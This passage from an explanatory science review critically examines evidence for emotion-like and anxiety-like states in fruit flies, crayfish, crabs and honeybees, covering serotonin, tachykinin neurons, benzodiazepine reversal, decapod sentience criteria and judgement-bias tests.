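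Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues suggest that serotonin may have an optimum level, so that too much and too little have similar effects. Dopamine works this way in primates, where both high and low levels impair working memory. An optimum could explain why two opposite changes had the same result in Würzburg. It could explain why the laboratories disagree only if they lowered the transporter by different amounts or their flies started with different levels of serotonin. That may well be so, but an explanation this flexible could fit almost any result. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that serotonin affects wall-following in flies, but not that it does so in the same direction as in mice.

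### Fear of the centre or interest in the edge?

The interpretation of all these results depends on why flies follow walls. Staying near a wall makes a mouse harder for a hawk to catch, but it gives a fly in a glass-topped arena no obvious protection. An exit would be at the arena's edge, and Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that flies follow walls at least partly to explore them.

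If wall-following is exploration, stress could increase it without causing an anxiety-like state. A starving fly has good reason to look for a way out. De la Flor and colleagues found that flies explore more after seeing a predator, so a threat might also lead a fly to investigate the edge. In their reply to reviewers, Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues reported that their flies no longer followed the wall persistently in arenas wider than about six centimetres. This casts doubt on the idea that flies follow walls because they dislike open space, since they should then dislike a larger arena more. However, other groups have seen flies avoid the centre of larger arenas.

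Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues chose small arenas to limit exploration. Flies in a large arena walk a lot in the first few minutes and then settle down, but flies in the small arenas did not show this early burst. The precaution is reasonable, but it removes only the exploration that fades quickly, and a fly could still keep checking the edge for an hour.

Two findings give better reasons to doubt that exploration is the whole explanation. Silencing the reward neurons moved flies towards the wall without making them walk more, and a fly that was exploring harder would probably cover more ground. A preference for the dark in the light/dark test is also difficult to explain as an interest in edges. For starved flies, exploration is at least as good an explanation as an emotion-like state. For flies that have just been rapped on a table or shocked, a negative state seems more likely, though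 wall-following alone would be weak evidence for it. An arena with a dark shelter in the middle would distinguish the two explanations, because a frightened fly should leave the wall for the shelter and an exploring fly should keep returning to the edge.

### Air puffs and the tachykinin neurons

Masato Tsuji and colleagues at the University of Tokyo avoided the problem of walls. In experiments published in 2023, they tested each fly alone, gluing it by its back to the tip of a needle and letting it walk on an 8 mm foam ball floating on air. Screens around the fly showed a small black square, and when the fly turned the ball, the square moved as if the fly had turned in a real room.

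The threat was ten half-second air puffs, delivered one per second. The flies walked faster at once and then gradually slowed to their normal pace, and more puffs tended to produce a higher top speed. Earlier experiments had found that repeated puffs produced the same lasting arousal and made flies startle more at an odour, and that a dopamine receptor regulated the extra walking.

The new finding was that flies turned until the square was behind them after the puffs, while flies that had received no puffs mostly ignored it. The researchers measured the distance walked away from the square, minus the distance walked towards it, as a share of the total, so faster walking alone could not produce this result. The effect appeared only after more than five puffs. It was still present six seconds after the puffs but had gone by ten.

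This is the kind of generalization that the shadow experiment lacked. The fly sensed the puffs with its antennae and saw the square with its eyes, and the square had not appeared while the air was blowing, so the fly had no reason to associate the two. But after the puffs, flies still walked towards a tall vertical bar, as they normally do. The difference makes sense for a defensive state, because a small dark object might be a predator and a tall bar probably isn't, but it also means that the state does not make everything the fly sees look worse.

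To find the cause, Tsuji and colleagues tested flies that lacked particular neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons use as neuromodulators. Flies without one called tachykinin did not avoid the square after the puffs, though they could see and walk normally and still walked faster when puffed. The researchers traced the effect to a single cluster of 20 to 30 neurons. Blocking the output of these neurons abolished the avoidance, and switching them on with light made flies avoid the square even when they had felt no puffs.

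Recordings showed how the cluster might combine the threat with the sight of the square. Activity in the neurons climbed as the puffs continued and took about ten seconds to return to normal. If the square appeared after the puffs, the activity also began to rise and fall four to eight times a second. The square alone did not cause this rhythm. Unthreatened flies avoided the square if the researchers used light to impose a rhythm of six cycles a second on the neurons while the flies looked at it. Slower or faster rhythms with the same amount of light did not have this effect. The six-cycle rhythm also weakened flies' attraction to the vertical bar.

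The cluster therefore passes both tests for avoidance of the square but fails both for walking. Flies with the cluster silenced still sped up after the puffs, and flies with the cluster switched on did not speed up significantly. In the analogy with the daily clock, the tachykinin neurons look more like one of the clock's outputs than the clock itself, because they control avoidance while something else controls the increase in walking.

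A central state may drive the avoidance through the tachykinin neurons and the walking through another route, or the puffs may set off two separate reactions. Only the first would support an emotion-like state in Anderson and Adolphs's sense. Tracing the neurons' connections would help to decide between them, but in 2023 the team did not yet know how the neurons fit into the wider circuitry of the brain, according to IRCN, the University of Tokyo institute that publicised the work.

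### Helplessness and a depression-like state

A threat that a fly cannot escape may have a different effect. When Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues gave flies a second set of electric shocks a day after the first, the flies again kept near the wall but, unlike the first time, did not walk more. The researchers compared this with learned helplessness, in which an animal that could not control a punishment does less to escape later. Batsching and colleagues had reported in 2016 that uncontrollable shocks depress a fly's walking for longer than shocks it can control.

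Lack of control defines learned helplessness, so a test for it needs a comparison with flies that receive exactly the same shocks but can stop them by their own behaviour. The Würzburg experiment had no such group, so its flies may instead have become used to the shocks or been weakened by those on the first day. Habituation is less likely, because flies that were used to the shocks should also have stopped going to the wall.

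Longer stress can produce what researchers call a depression-like state. Ries and colleagues reported in 2017 that three days of repeated vibration made flies less active. They also reported that lithium, which doctors prescribe for mood disorders, reversed the change, as did a chemical the body uses to make serotonin. This state lasts far longer than arousal after a puff of air and is closer to a mood than to an emotion. The drug results are suggestive, but a treatment that simply makes flies more active would also reverse the change, so interpreting them requires knowing how the same treatments affect unstressed flies.

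### Cells that hold the state

After their shadow experiment, Gibson and colleagues ultimately hoped to find the specific neurons that emotion primitives depend on, and to learn whether mice or even humans share them (World Economic Forum, *Can fruit flies help us understand human emotion?*, 2015). Later experiments, which used walls and air puffs instead of shadows, found neurons and genes that change how a stressed fly behaves. But those neurons may not be the ones that keep a fly in an emotion-like state after the threat has gone.

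The activity of the tachykinin neurons adds up over repeated puffs and then decays, as a leaky integrator's would, and it fades over about the same period as the avoidance. These neurons may hold the memory of the threat themselves, or they may equally be following other neurons that hold it. One way to find out would be to silence them for a second or two just after the last puff and then let them fire again. If the fly still avoided the square, something else must have held the state in the meantime.

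Activation experiments are also hard to interpret because behaviour can feed back into the brain. *Avoidance engages dopaminergic punishment in Drosophila*, a 2025 preprint, reports that making flies walk backwards, which is part of how they avoid things, engages signals of negative valence. This fits William James's theory that emotions follow from bodily responses. If moving as though threatened can put a fly into a negative state, an experimenter who activates a neuron and sees several signs of threat may have triggered a movement that then caused the other signs.

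In research connected with aggression, Jung, Anderson and colleagues reported in 2020 on neurons that work within an integrator to sustain a persistent state in flies. A convincing candidate neuron for the state that follows a shadow would have to stay active after the paddle had gone, and more strongly after five shadows than after one. Silencing it in that interval should both slow the fly down and make it return to its food sooner. If silencing it only stopped the running, the neuron would be part of the system that controls running.

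## Chemistry and drugs: anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish

After half an hour of electric shocks, a crayfish avoids light for at least another half hour, even in a tank where it has never been shocked. After an injection of chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug from the same family as diazepam, it goes back into lit places. *Anxiety-like behavior in crayfish is controlled by serotonin* (Fossat, Bacqué-Cazenave and colleagues, 2014) concluded that crayfish have a form of anxiety similar to that of vertebrates. The crayfish researchers changed the animals' chemistry in several ways to find out what caused the avoidance, whereas Gibson and colleagues had only watched what flies did after a shadow.

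### The underwater maze

The researchers, at the University of Bordeaux, adapted the elevated plus-maze, a test for rats and mice. The maze is a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones, and rodents that have had electric shocks tend to stay in the walled arms. The crayfish version was under water and had two dark arms and two lit arms around a small central zone. The lit arms were at only about 50 lux, roughly the level of a dim living room, and the dark arms were at about 10.

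Each crayfish started in the middle and could walk freely for ten minutes. The researchers recorded how long it spent in each arm, how soon it first entered one, and how often it stopped at the edge of a lit arm and turned back. They called the share of attempts that ended this way the retreat ratio. Rodents also hesitate at the edge of places they avoid, and researchers call this behaviour risk assessment.

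The 55 unstressed crayfish explored the whole maze. They spent about 43 per cent of their time in the dark arms, 36 per cent in the lit arms and the rest in the middle. On average they took 49 seconds to enter a dark arm and 92 seconds to enter a lit one. They had only a slight preference for the dark, which left plenty of room for stress to increase it.

Other crayfish first went into a separate tank, where a short burst of electric current passed through the water every five seconds. The bursts made them flip their tails, which is how crayfish swim backwards to escape. In the maze, these crayfish either rarely entered the lit arms or soon left them.

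The shocks had stopped by the time the crayfish entered the maze, which was new to them, so their avoidance of the light arms was not a direct response to the current. They also probably had not learned to associate light with shocks. In the group's later experiments, the shock tank was lit at 15 lux, almost as dim as the dark arms, so crayfish that had learned to avoid the tank's brightness would have avoided the dark arms instead.

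The researchers varied the length of the stress from one minute to two hours. Time in the lit arms fell as the stress got longer, up to 30 minutes, and then levelled off. They also stressed some crayfish for 30 minutes and made them wait before entering the maze. These crayfish still strongly avoided the lit arms after a 30-minute wait, but no longer did after 90 minutes. This is much better evidence of persistence than the result from Tsuji's flies, which stopped avoiding a black square within ten seconds of the last air puff. A slowly fading burst of movement could not last 30 minutes.

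The exact times are less certain. The unstressed group contained 55 crayfish, but the other groups behind these two curves contained only 5 to 18. The researchers' practice is to test each animal only once, so each point on a curve comes from different animals. The return to "normal" at 90 minutes means that the difference from unstressed crayfish was no longer statistically significant, which can easily happen in a small group even if some avoidance remains.

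### Raising and blocking serotonin

Stressed crayfish had more serotonin in their brains than unstressed ones, though not in the nerve cord that runs along the body. To test whether the extra serotonin caused the crayfish to avoid light, Fossat and colleagues injected serotonin into unstressed crayfish, which then avoided the lit arms about as much as shocked ones did. They injected another group with two drugs that block serotonin receptors, mianserin and methysergide, before giving them the same shocks. Those crayfish did not avoid the light afterwards.

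Serotonin therefore passes both of the tests that researchers apply to a fly's neurons.

The injection was a very large dose, however. When the Bordeaux group measured brain serotonin in 2015, unstressed crayfish had 277 picograms per milligram of brain and strongly shocked crayfish had 451. Fifteen minutes after an injection, the level was 1,350, about three times that of the shocked animals. Such a dose might have effects that the animal's own serotonin does not. *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior* (Bacqué-Cazenave, Bharatiya and colleagues, 2020), a review partly by the same group, reports, for example, that serotonin makes crustacean motor neurons fire more at one concentration and less at a concentration ten times higher.

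The blocking experiment is better evidence because it involves only the serotonin that the crayfish release themselves. However, the blockers are known mainly from work on vertebrates, and according to the 2020 review, invertebrate serotonin receptors respond differently to drugs. The Bordeaux group addressed this in 2015 by giving crayfish the blockers and then serotonin. The serotonin no longer caused avoidance, so the drugs do counteract it in crayfish, though they may also have other effects.

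Serotonin might also act on the eyes. Crayfish eyestalks contain a lot of it, and the amount of one serotonin receptor there differs between the light and dark phases of the day. If stress makes the eyes more sensitive, a lit arm may look brighter to a shocked crayfish, which would then avoid it more even if nothing else about its state had changed. A maze with equal light everywhere, two sheltered arms and two open arms could test this.

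### Chlordiazepoxide and the problem of sedation

Fossat and colleagues gave chlordiazepoxide to crayfish that had received shocks or serotonin. Both groups went back into the lit arms, and the effect depended on the dose. The drug acts on GABA receptors, as does diazepam, which moved flies away from the wall in the 2016 experiments.

Several results suggest that chlordiazepoxide did not make crayfish seem less anxious merely by making them drowsy, as benzodiazepines do to people. A drowsy crayfish might wander into a lit arm and be too sluggish to leave, and the researchers would record it as less anxious. Unstressed crayfish that received the drug walked as much as before and spent about as long in the lit arms. Injected serotonin made crayfish avoid the lit arms and slowed them down, and chlordiazepoxide removed the avoidance without changing the slowing. The drug also did not prevent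 the rise in blood glucose that occurs when hormones release a stressed crayfish's energy reserves, so it had evidently not shut down the whole response to stress.

The test on unstressed crayfish is good evidence against sedation but much weaker evidence that chlordiazepoxide acts only on a stressed animal's state. The drug might make any crayfish indifferent to light, and unstressed crayfish were nearly indifferent already. If the drug had made them divide their time evenly between lit and dark arms, their time in the lit arms would have risen only from about 36 to 39 per cent, which is probably too small a change to detect in a small group. Repeating the test with a light bright enough for unstressed crayfish to avoid strongly would show whether the drug also reduces ordinary avoidance.

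The glucose result also matters for whether the crayfish are in a central state. Serotonin raised blood glucose, slowed walking and increased avoidance, so it acts on something that, like the fly's daily clock, controls several responses. Chlordiazepoxide changed the avoidance but not the glucose or the slowing, so it seems to act on one branch of the response, much as the tachykinin neurons in flies control avoidance but not walking speed. The drug could remove the crayfish's avoidance while leaving much of the underlying state unchanged, just as a beta blocker can stop a nervous speaker's hands from shaking without making her less nervous.

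### Stronger shocks and dopamine

In a 2015 study, the Bordeaux group varied the strength of the current instead of its duration. Currents below 4 milliamps had no significant effect on how much the crayfish avoided the lit arms. Above that, avoidance grew with the current, and after 10 milliamps crayfish spent 8 per cent of their time in the lit arms, compared with 40 per cent for controls. This is good evidence of scalability, since both stronger and longer stress produced more avoidance.

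The average could have risen only because more animals responded, as with the flies under shadows. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing individuals. Stressed crayfish with more serotonin in their brains spent less time in the light, and differences in serotonin accounted for about a third of the variation between animals, which is a substantial link.

Dopamine served as a comparison because it is chemically similar to serotonin and is also a neuromodulator. Shocks raised dopamine only slightly, from 82 to 103 picograms per milligram, and the change was not statistically significant. A crayfish's dopamine level also didn't predict how much it avoided the light. When the researchers injected dopamine, the crayfish explored the lit arms as usual and their blood glucose did not rise. So an injection alone does not make a crayfish avoid light, and not every neuromodulator has that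 effect.

The same experiments suggest that chlordiazepoxide is less effective than the 2014 paper implies. That paper's summary states that the drug "abolished" the avoidance, but in 2015, shocked crayfish that received it spent 24 per cent of their time in the lit arms, compared with 8 per cent for shocked crayfish that did not and 40 per cent for the controls. The drug reversed about half of the effect. It did not significantly change brain serotonin, which is consistent with it acting at a later step, although serotonin was measured in only six of the drugged crayfish.

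Electric currents too weak to make crayfish flip their tails did not cause avoidance. In lobsters, the neurons that trigger a tail flip also excite neurons that release serotonin, so tail-flipping may be what raises serotonin in shocked crayfish. Adolphs does not count the tail-flip circuit as emotional, but it could set off a longer-lasting state elsewhere in the nervous system. The escape would then come before the state, as in William James's theory of emotion.

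### Losing a fight

In *Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish*, Bacqué-Cazenave, Cattaert and colleagues (2017) tested a more natural threat than electric current. They put pairs of males that had lived alone for at least three weeks in a small aquarium for 20 minutes. The two usually explored for about a minute, then fought on and off for about six until one retreated. For the remaining 13 minutes, the winner kept approaching and attacking the loser, more than twice as often per minute as during the fighting. The researchers called this harassment and compared it with psychological harassment in people. A simpler explanation is that the winner was trying to drive the loser away, but the loser could not leave. The researchers think the two would have separated at once in the wild.

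In the maze, losers spent 18 per cent of their time in the lit arms, compared with 30 per cent for winners and 32 per cent for crayfish that had stayed alone. The encounter itself probably made losers avoid light. If losers had only been more timid to begin with, winners would have spent more time in the light than isolated crayfish, and the average for winners and losers together would have been about 32 per cent instead of the 24 per cent observed.

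Losers avoided light more if the winner had attacked them more often after their defeat (a correlation of 0.55 across 23 pairs). Attacks during the fight were barely correlated with avoidance (0.06). Bacqué-Cazenave and colleagues concluded that the harassment after defeat caused most of the avoidance. The correlations support this conclusion, but with so few pairs the difference between them could be partly due to chance.

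Methysergide again prevented the avoidance of light. When the researchers injected it into the smaller crayfish before a fight, those that lost still retreated, but they then spent 35 per cent of their time in the lit arms. So retreating from an opponent and avoiding light afterwards are separate responses, and only the second depended on the serotonin receptors that the drug blocks.

The fights strengthen the case for an emotion-like state because shocks and attacks, two very different causes, led to the same change in behaviour. This is the outward pattern we would expect from the convergence in Adolphs's structural threshold. But losers also flip their tails to escape winners, so shocks and attacks might both change behaviour through that movement. The researchers counted tail flips during the encounters. If losers that were attacked more avoided light more even when they had flipped their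 tails equally often, something other than the escape movement would have to connect the attacks to the avoidance.

Two of the results don't fit neatly with the simple account that stress raises serotonin, serotonin causes avoidance and the drug restores normal behaviour.

The brains of crayfish that won fights contained 486 picograms of serotonin per milligram, compared with 691 in losers and 236 in isolated crayfish. The winners' level was slightly higher than that of the shocked crayfish in the 2015 study, yet winners explored the lit arms as much as isolated animals did. The total amount of serotonin in the brain therefore can't determine avoidance. Bacqué-Cazenave and colleagues suggest that separate serotonin pathways control aggression and avoidance, possibly at different concentrations. That is plausible, but nobody had yet traced such pathways in crayfish.

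Losers given chlordiazepoxide spent 54 per cent of their time in the lit arms, while crayfish that had never fought spent 32 per cent. Only seven losers got the drug, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily as chance. If the drug had only removed the effect of losing, they should have spent about 32 per cent of their time there too. They seem to have preferred the light, or at least to have stayed in it for some reason other than calm.

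### What a drug reversal can show

Bacqué-Cazenave and colleagues claimed too much when they wrote that the drug's effect confirmed that the losers' behaviour is homologous to human anxiety, meaning that both descend from the same trait in a common ancestor. Crustacean GABA receptors, like human ones, are sensitive to benzodiazepines, so the drug could change a crayfish's behaviour even if that behaviour isn't anxiety. Benzodiazepines also stop epileptic seizures, which aren't a form of anxiety.

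Still, chlordiazepoxide reduced the stressed crayfish's avoidance without making them sluggish, as it should if the avoidance works like anxiety. It could instead have done nothing, slowed every crayfish down or made the stressed ones hide more, so the result makes an anxiety-like state more likely.

Testing more drugs could strengthen the argument. Like chlordiazepoxide, buspirone reduces anxiety in people, but it acts mainly on serotonin receptors. If both drugs made shocked crayfish enter the light, while drugs that relax muscles or prevent seizures without reducing human anxiety did not, one shared receptor could not easily explain the pattern. If buspirone had no such effect, the result would be harder to interpret, because crayfish serotonin receptors may not respond to it as human ones do.

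Even among vertebrates, chlordiazepoxide does not give consistent results. Adult zebrafish tend to avoid light, and *Examining behavioural test sensitivity and locomotor proxies of anxiety-like behaviour in zebrafish* reports that the drug did not change how long they spent in a lit zone. Other groups had seen an effect at different doses, and tank colour and room brightness also affect the outcome. Zebrafish larvae avoid the dark instead, and *Identification of environmental stressors and validation of light preference* reports that chlordiazepoxide and buspirone both reduced this avoidance.

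The drug reduced the larvae's avoidance of the dark, so at least in fish, it can't work just by making light more attractive or harder to see. But it also affected unstressed larvae, which makes it more plausible that chlordiazepoxide reduces avoidance in general, and that unstressed crayfish showed no change because they had so little avoidance to reduce.

### More serotonin, less avoidance

Serotonin does not have the same effect in every animal, though one might expect it to if crayfish anxiety and human anxiety share a mechanism. Stress raised serotonin in crayfish brains, whereas shaking lowered it in the blood of honeybees. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the amount in the blood can fall while the amount released in the brain rises.

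Shore crabs are a closer comparison because, like crayfish and shrimps, they are decapod crustaceans. In *Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness*, Hamilton, Kwan and colleagues (2016) kept striped shore crabs for 15 minutes in seawater containing fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac. Fluoxetine blocks the serotonin transporter, so it should leave more serotonin between neurons. The researchers later put each crab in a tank that was half light and half dark. Over five minutes, crabs from plain seawater spent 200 seconds on the dark side, and crabs given the higher dose of fluoxetine spent 132. The two groups walked at the same speed.

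Crayfish with extra serotonin avoided light more, while crabs given fluoxetine, which should also have raised their serotonin, avoided it less. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the sudden excess may have activated receptors that make neurons release less serotonin, so that fluoxetine reduced serotonin's effect. They did not measure serotonin in the crabs, so this is a guess. The evidence that fluoxetine made the crabs avoid light less is also modest. The difference between crabs on the higher dose and controls was only just statistically significant, and all 18 of the higher-dose crabs were tested in 2015, while about two-thirds of the controls were tested in 2014.

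Fluoxetine may also have effects that don't involve serotonin. Researchers can test for this by giving it to animals that cannot make serotonin. In *Tryptophan hydroxylase (TRH) loss of function mutations induce growth and behavioral defects*, fluoxetine weakened the response to light in normal water fleas but not in mutants that cannot make serotonin, so this effect seems to depend on serotonin in that species. The same experiment in shore crabs would make the conflict with the crayfish results much clearer.

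A different laboratory found an effect in swimming-crab larvae in the same direction as in crayfish (Zhai, Fu and colleagues, 2024, *Metabolomics Reveal Key Metabolic Pathway Responses to Anxiety State Regulated by Serotonin*). After 30 minutes in a serotonin solution, the larvae avoided the centre of small round wells, as anxious rodents do in an open box. Larvae that then spent 30 minutes in clonazepam, also a benzodiazepine, returned to the centre.

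This supports the crayfish result, but the evidence that clonazepam reversed the effect is weak. The larvae given clonazepam received it in fresh solution, so the serotonin had half an hour to wear off before the test. The methods section describes no group that spent the same half hour in plain seawater, so it isn't clear whether the clonazepam or the delay brought the larvae back to the centre.

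Studies of vertebrates don't establish whether serotonin normally raises or lowers anxiety. In *Anxiolytic-like effects of acute serotonin-releasing agents in zebrafish models of anxiety*, fish given fenfluramine, which makes neurons release serotonin, spent more time in a white compartment. Their response resembled that of the shore crabs rather than the crayfish. Zhai and colleagues point out that drugs like fluoxetine reduce anxiety in people but can increase it in rats after a single dose.

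The shore crabs are therefore not strong evidence that crayfish lack an anxiety-like state, since serotonin can raise or lower avoidance even in animals that researchers readily describe as anxious. But this variation also weakens the argument that serotonin points to a shared state. If a rise and a fall in avoidance both count as serotonin "controlling anxiety", then finding that serotonin matters in a new species is little evidence that its state resembles ours. In their 2020 review, Bacqué-Cazenave and colleagues also list roles for serotonin in movement, sleep, feeding and aggression, and conclude that it mostly strengthens or weakens behaviours instead of switching particular ones on or off.

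### The 2021 review of decapod sentience

A team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch assessed the crayfish experiments in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), a report on whether British animal welfare law should cover decapods. The team asked whether the animals have feelings such as pain or distress, which goes beyond asking whether they have emotion-like states. They used eight criteria, covering the nervous system and behaviour, and stated how confident they were that each group of animals met each one. They did not regard any single criterion as conclusive.

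Birch and colleagues had "very high confidence" that crayfish and their close relatives, the clawed lobsters, meet the criterion about whether drugs alter an animal's responses. They were impressed by the sample sizes, 267 crayfish in 2014 and 130 in 2015, and by the agreement between the shock and fighting experiments. They also cited a similar result in an amphipod, a small shrimp-like crustacean that is not a decapod. They seem right to be confident that serotonin and chlordiazepoxide affect light avoidance. But the totals are less reassuring than they look, because the experimenters divided the crayfish among many treatments, and several important groups had fewer than ten animals.

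Birch and colleagues found the same experiments "not compelling" as evidence for another criterion, that an animal weighs a threat against a possible reward. Stressed crayfish give up exploring to avoid light, but a simpler mechanism could produce this behaviour. The roundworm *C. elegans* takes more risks when it is hungry because hunger dampens its detection of threats. Stress might have the opposite effect in crayfish, making them more sensitive to threats without any part of the brain comparing threats and rewards.

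The reviewers had high or very high confidence that crayfish and clawed lobsters meet three of the eight criteria, the minimum for what their scheme calls "substantial evidence" of sentience. One of the three was supported by the drug experiments, so the grade depended on them. The other two were having sensory neurons that detect harm and having brain regions that combine information. The reviewers recommended that the law treat all decapods as sentient.

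Some popular accounts went further. An article in The Conversation about the review claimed the findings reveal that crayfish have mental states whose brain mechanisms and behaviour resemble those of anxiety. Robert Elwood, a biologist in Belfast who studies stress in invertebrates, was more careful when the experiment first appeared. According to The Scientist's *Anxious Crayfish*, he thought the behaviour was consistent with anxiety but added that "you cannot ask a crayfish how it feels".

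The simpler mechanism that Birch and colleagues describe weakens the claim of an emotion-like state less than the claim of sentience. Becoming more sensitive to threats is a large part of what anxiety does, and an animal could do it without feeling anything. The case for an emotion-like state depends on how far the sensitivity extends. In the maze, the light was the only unpleasant thing the crayfish faced. If shocked crayfish also took longer to approach food in the open and reacted more strongly to a light touch, and if blocking serotonin reversed all these changes together, they would be much harder to explain as a change in one response.

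## Choices under ambiguity: shaken honeybees

Undisturbed crayfish already slightly prefer the dark, so shocks may only have strengthened an existing response. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) used cues that honeybees had only just learned. They taught the bees that one odour meant sugar and another meant something worse, shook half of them for a minute, and then tested them all with mixtures of the two. Shaken bees held back from some of the odours more often than unshaken bees did. The researchers called this a pessimistic bias and suggested that honeybees "could be regarded as exhibiting emotions".

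### From anxious people to rats

Anxious people tend to see threats in things that may be harmless. Bee-ing Human, a research project at Newcastle University, describes a 1991 experiment in which the psychologist Michael Eysenck and colleagues gave people ambiguous sentences, including one about "little Emily's growth". "Growth" could mean an increase in height or a tumour, and anxious people were more likely to think of the tumour.

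Animals cannot report how they understood a sentence, so researchers test them with ambiguous cues instead. They teach the animal that one cue predicts something good and a similar cue predicts something bad. They then change the animal's state, for instance by stressing it, and present cues that lie between the two. A judgement bias is a shift in how the animal responds to these ambiguous cues. If stress makes it respond as though they predicted something bad, researchers call the bias pessimistic.

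Emma Harding, Liz Paul and Mike Mendl at the University of Bristol introduced the test in 2004. Their rats learned to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to leave it alone when they heard another, to avoid a burst of white noise. Some of the rats then moved to unpredictable housing, where they might find their cage tilted, their bedding damp or a strange rat inside. According to the university's *Rats may be pessimistic too*, these rats were less likely than the others to treat in-between tones as a sign of food. The clearest difference was that they were slower to press for the food tone and the tones closest to it. Judging by its statistics, the experiment used only nine rats.

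The trained cues help distinguish pessimism from a loss of appetite. A rat that has lost its appetite should press less for every tone, including the one it knows means food. Ideally, a pessimistic animal still responds normally to both trained cues, because it knows what they mean, and changes only its response to the ambiguous ones. But the Bristol rats were also slower to respond to the food tone, so the researchers tested appetite and activity separately and found no difference between the two groups.

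### An hour of training and a minute of shaking

Bateson and colleagues took worker bees from an outdoor colony, strapped each one into a small harness, fed it until it was full and left it for about 24 hours. A harnessed bee can still extend its proboscis, the tube it drinks through, and a hungry one does so when it expects sugar. They could therefore record a yes or no response each time they presented an odour.

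The odours were mixtures of 1-hexanol and 2-octanone. A mixture of one part hexanol to nine parts octanone (1:9) always came with a good sugar solution. The reverse mixture (9:1) came with bitter quinine for two groups of bees, and with a much weaker sugar solution for a third. We can call the 9:1 mixture the punished odour, although the third group received no real punishment. Each bee had six trials with each odour, in a mixed order and five minutes apart.

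Straight after training, half of the bees spent 60 seconds on a vortex mixer, a laboratory machine for shaking test tubes. The researchers meant this to imitate the shaking of a nest under attack by a predator such as a honey badger. The other bees stayed undisturbed. Within five minutes of the shaking, both groups began the test, in which each bee smelled the two trained odours and three new mixtures (3:7, 1:1 and 7:3) in random order, with no sugar or quinine after any of them.

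The results came from 69 undisturbed bees and 78 shaken ones. Shaken bees extended the proboscis less often to the punished odour and to its nearest neighbour, the 7:3 mixture, but their response to the rewarded odour did not change measurably (p = 0.706). The effect of shaking therefore depended on the odour (p = 0.005). If shaking had the same effect at every odour, a difference this large would turn up by chance in about one experiment in 200.

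The unchanged response to the rewarded odour rules out the possibility that shaken bees were too exhausted to move or had lost interest in sugar, since either should have reduced that response too. A poorer sense of smell, caused by damaged antennae or dizziness, does not fit the results either. It should have made the bees confuse the odours more and respond to them more similarly, but shaken bees' responses to the odours became less alike.

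### A shifted curve and a steeper one

Shaking most changed the bees' response to the punished odour, whose meaning they had supposedly learned. This is hard to explain as pessimism, because a pessimistic bee should be most affected by an ambiguous odour, and the 1:1 mixture is the obvious candidate. Bateson and colleagues noted that the result differed from earlier experiments on vertebrates, and Scientific American's *Emotional bees* also remarked on the difference.

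The bees' responses to the five odours form a curve called a generalization gradient. Pessimism and sharper discrimination can both lower the response to the punished odour, but they change the curve differently. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the difference.

| Share of bees extending the proboscis | 1:9 (rewarded) | 3:7 | 1:1 | 7:3 | 9:1 (punished) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed bees | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
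| Uniform shift towards pessimism | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Sharper discrimination | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Both together | 70% | 55% | 40% | 25% | 10% |

In the experiment, the gap between the bees' response rates to the rewarded and punished odours grew, so a uniform shift cannot be the whole explanation. A uniform shift would make the bees respond less to everything and leave the gap at 40 percentage points, while sharper discrimination between the odours would widen it to 60.

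Sharper discrimination alone does not fit perfectly either, because it should also have raised the response to the rewarded odour. That response may not have risen because every bee that would respond to the odour already did. Or shaking may have made the bees both more discriminating and more reluctant to respond, and the two effects would then cancel out at the rewarded odour, as they do in the bottom row of the table.

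Responses to the 1:1 mixture should help to distinguish sharper discrimination from added pessimism, because only pessimism would lower them. Bateson and colleagues reported no significant drop. But an experiment with about 70 bees in each group would usually miss a fall from 50 to 40 per cent, so some pessimism could have gone undetected.

Researchers can measure the steepness of a bee's gradient separately from its overall level. Geraldine Wright, who also worked on the shaking experiment, had earlier done so with Kottcamp and Thomson in *Generalization Mediates Sensitivity to Complex Odor Features in the Honeybee* (2008). They found that different kinds of training changed the slope of the gradient, and that rewarding one odour but not a similar one also lowered the bees' responses overall. Reporting both measures for the shaken bees, with the uncertainty in each, would show how much reluctance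 to respond is consistent with the data.

There are good reasons to think shaking could make bees better at telling odours apart. Baciadonna and colleagues still list this explanation in their 2026 review and attribute the effect to arousal and neuromodulators such as octopamine. They also describe a proposal that stress makes an insect's brain release such chemicals, making the insect more alert and more sensitive to odours. The shaking came immediately after training, so it could also have strengthened the bees' memory of which odour was which. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, suggest that bad experiences may narrow the range of cues an animal accepts, though they tested only good experiences.

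### Was the punished odour ambiguous too?

Bateson and colleagues replied that the task was evidently hard for the bees. Vertebrates in these tests usually train for days, whereas the bees had only 12 trials, and some undisturbed bees still extended the proboscis to the punished odour. For those bees the punished odour was itself ambiguous, so a pessimistic state could change their response to it.

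This explains how an effect could appear at the punished odour, but not why it was larger there than at the midpoint. A bee unsure about the 9:1 mixture should have been at least as unsure about the 1:1 mixture, which was equally far from both odours it had learned.

A better defence comes from a distinction that the researchers draw only briefly. They write that shaking might change either how likely a bee thinks punishment is or how much punishment matters to it. Suppose a bee expects sugar with probability *p* and quinine with probability 1 − *p*. If the sugar is worth *R* and the quinine costs *C*, extending the proboscis is worth, on average,

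*pR* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

If shaking makes quinine seem worse by an amount *d*, this value falls by (1 − *p*)*d*. The fall is a tenth of *d* for an odour that the bee is 90 per cent sure means sugar, half of *d* for the 1:1 mixture if the bee thinks sugar and quinine equally likely, and nine-tenths of *d* for an odour that the bee is 90 per cent sure means quinine. The curve therefore becomes steeper even though the bee smells the odours no better. A steeper curve is thus compatible with a negative state, as long as the state makes bad outcomes matter more.

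The third group of bees is a problem for this defence. Their second odour brought weak sugar instead of quinine, so they had nothing bitter to avoid, and shaking should have affected them less. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between the groups (p = 0.889). But the groups averaged only about 50 bees, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

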